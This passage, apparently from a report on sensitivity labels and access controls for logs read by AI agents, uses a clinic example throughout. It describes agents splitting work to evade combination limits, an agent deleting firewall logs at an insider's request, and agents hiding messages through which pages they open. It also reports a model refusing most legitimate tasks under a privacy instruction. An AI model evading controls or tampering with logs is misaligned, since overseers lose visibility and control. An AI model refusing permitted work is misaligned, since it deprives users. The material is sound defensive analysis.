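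Labeling each source correctly is not enough when an agent can read several. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, therefore proposes that a system should be able to define which combinations of sources someone may use and enforce those limits before it returns a combined result. Consulting firms similarly bar a consultant who has read one client's files from opening a competitor's.

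At the clinic, an agent could open a new source only if that source and those it had already read contained no forbidden combination. Twenty sources can form more than a million combinations, but the clinic would only have to list the smallest dangerous ones, because adding a source cannot make a dangerous combination safe. For example, a rule against reading both the request log and the appointment list would also forbid reading those two with the staff rota.

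Agents could get around this rule by dividing the work. One might read the log and write "user 48213 failed at 09:14" in a ticket, and another might match the ticket with the appointment list. Restrictions on the log therefore have to apply to anything an agent derives from it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) concludes that tracking data in this way is best suited to leaks that come from combining sources, while ordinary access control remains the main protection because it limits what agents can see to begin with. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that passes risk labels along with tasks and messages, but the system works only if the sources can still be identified at every handover.

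Such controls can fail without an attacker. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, describes a business platform that was supposed to limit each session to one workspace. When it failed to set the limit, it silently gave the user wider access. The engineers changed it to refuse the request instead.

Other designs monitor the agent while it works. *RATION* (2026) adds up risk across an agent's actions and intervenes when the total is too high. Its example counts actions that change data or run programs, which is better suited to preventing sabotage than inference. At the clinic, an agent could name a patient just by reading two files. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) is closer to an inference test. Before the agent shares anything, it simulates what the recipient could work out. For instance, someone who knows a person's workplace might infer a health condition from a calendar entry. But the simulation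 relies on a guess about what else the recipient knows.

A list of forbidden combinations can block only those that someone has already found to be dangerous. It also cannot remove what a model learned in training, which is enough for the model to identify some people without a search. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combining data as one of the two main gaps.

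### Deleting logs before better readers arrive

A stored log can become more revealing as models improve and outside information accumulates. Li warns that future systems may have better access to material behind paywalls or in internal databases. The elliptic-curve seeds had been public for 26 years before a model explained them.

Keeping logs for less time limits what any later reader can combine. If a patient visits the booking site twice a month, 200 days of logs contain about 13 visits and 30 days contain two. If each visit gives a weak, independent signal with an AUC of 0.55, the shorter period lowers the combined AUC from 0.67 to 0.57. Shorter retention gives much less protection for facts that a single line reveals, such as a visit to the fertility page, which is sensitive from the first day. The clinic also cannot delete copies that thieves have already taken.

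Security teams have good reason to keep logs longer, because intruders may go unnoticed for more than 200 days. The clinic could let engineers read the full log for 30 days, then move it to a sealed archive that two people must open together. This would prevent casual reading, but a thief who obtained the archive and its key could still read everything.

The clinic could also set a separate retention period for each field, based on how long the underlying fact stays sensitive. The feature switch is secret only until the service launches, and a password is useful only until someone changes it. A diagnosis may remain sensitive for life, so the clinic should delete the department paths sooner than the error numbers.

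### Controlling who can write to logs

A label usually limits who can read data, but logs also need limits on who can change them. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents so they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

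The clinic could record who can influence each field to help guard against planted instructions and hidden messages. An administrator sets the hostname, the server calculates the response size, and anyone on the internet can choose much of the path in a request. An AI reader should be most cautious with the path. A trusted program should also record what an agent did, so that the agent cannot choose the wording. The agent could still send a hidden message by choosing which pages to open, but it would have fewer ways to do so.

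The agencies also want organisations to log agents' prompts, tool use, memory and internal reasoning. This is sensible for oversight, but such logs contain the content that telemetry is supposed to leave out. If the clinic logged its booking assistant this way, the log would include patients' descriptions of their symptoms, so it should have the same label as the medical notes from the start.

### Objections to stricter labels

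The data may pass the test only because the clinic chose a weak reader. A repeatable success is good evidence that the data is sensitive, but a failure is weak evidence about what other readers could do. A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty about the reader tested. If that reader identifies none of n randomly chosen patients, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a test of 100 patients, that is 3%, or 1,500 of the clinic's 50,000 patients.

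A test is stronger when it covers more patients, uses several models and allows a generous budget. Radway and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they had eight GPUs and limited the analysis to three minutes per person, while large advertising companies have far more computing power. But no test can rule out a future reader with a better method. Differential privacy can limit what any reader infers, but engineers cannot use it for logs that they need to read line by line. No adequate solution exists for those logs, so their label should list the readers that failed and not call the data safe.

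Labels could also go out of date with every new model. At $10 a case, testing 200 cases costs $2,000 for one reader and one type of data. The clinic could afford that occasionally, but a company with thousands of log formats could not repeat it for every release. To keep the work manageable, the company could group similar formats and retest only after a major change, such as a much stronger model, a new field or a newly published dataset. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the ICO already expects organisations that rely on anonymity to review their assessments periodically and to watch for new technology and public data. Changing a label does not protect data that has already been published or copied by a vendor.

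Overclassification is a more immediate danger for people who defend systems. Under one early rule for secure computers, a file took on the highest label of anything open at the same time, so a dictionary became secret when someone used it to check a secret report. If telemetry labels spread like this, engineers could soon lose access to harmless metrics.

Stricter labels do not have to stop automated analysis. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) describes a support tool that groups similar log lines, has language models diagnose a representative set, and copies the results to the rest. It runs on ordinary processors, so a company could use it on restricted logs without sending them to an outside host. General bans on linking records can be more damaging. When Ko and colleagues told models to protect privacy, Claude 4.5's success rate on tasks involving a named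 person, such as checking whether a customer was posting fake reviews, fell from 99% to 45%, while GPT-5's fell only from 87% to 82%. Defenders therefore need a quick way to get permission for a specific investigation.

The reply is weaker for research. Thees and colleagues withheld even their simulated location traces, because the traces were detailed enough to identify the volunteers. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the experiment on the same data. An organisation could let approved researchers work with the data on its premises, but this would exclude many people who might find mistakes.

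The conflict is sharpest in the oversight of AI computing, because inspectors can detect training from power readings and GPU counters only if those readings are informative. A company could label the data "restricted" and refuse to share it. One solution is to have the label allow authorised inspectors to read the data. Another is to run the training detector inside the data centre and send out only the result.

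Inspectors who receive only a verdict cannot check whether the company disguised its training or tampered with the meter. The raw readings could help them check, but may also reveal information about the company's models. Coarser readings could protect the company's secrets, but would make training harder to detect. A label can specify who sees the detailed readings, but governments and companies would still have to agree on how much commercial secrecy to give up for reliable inspection.
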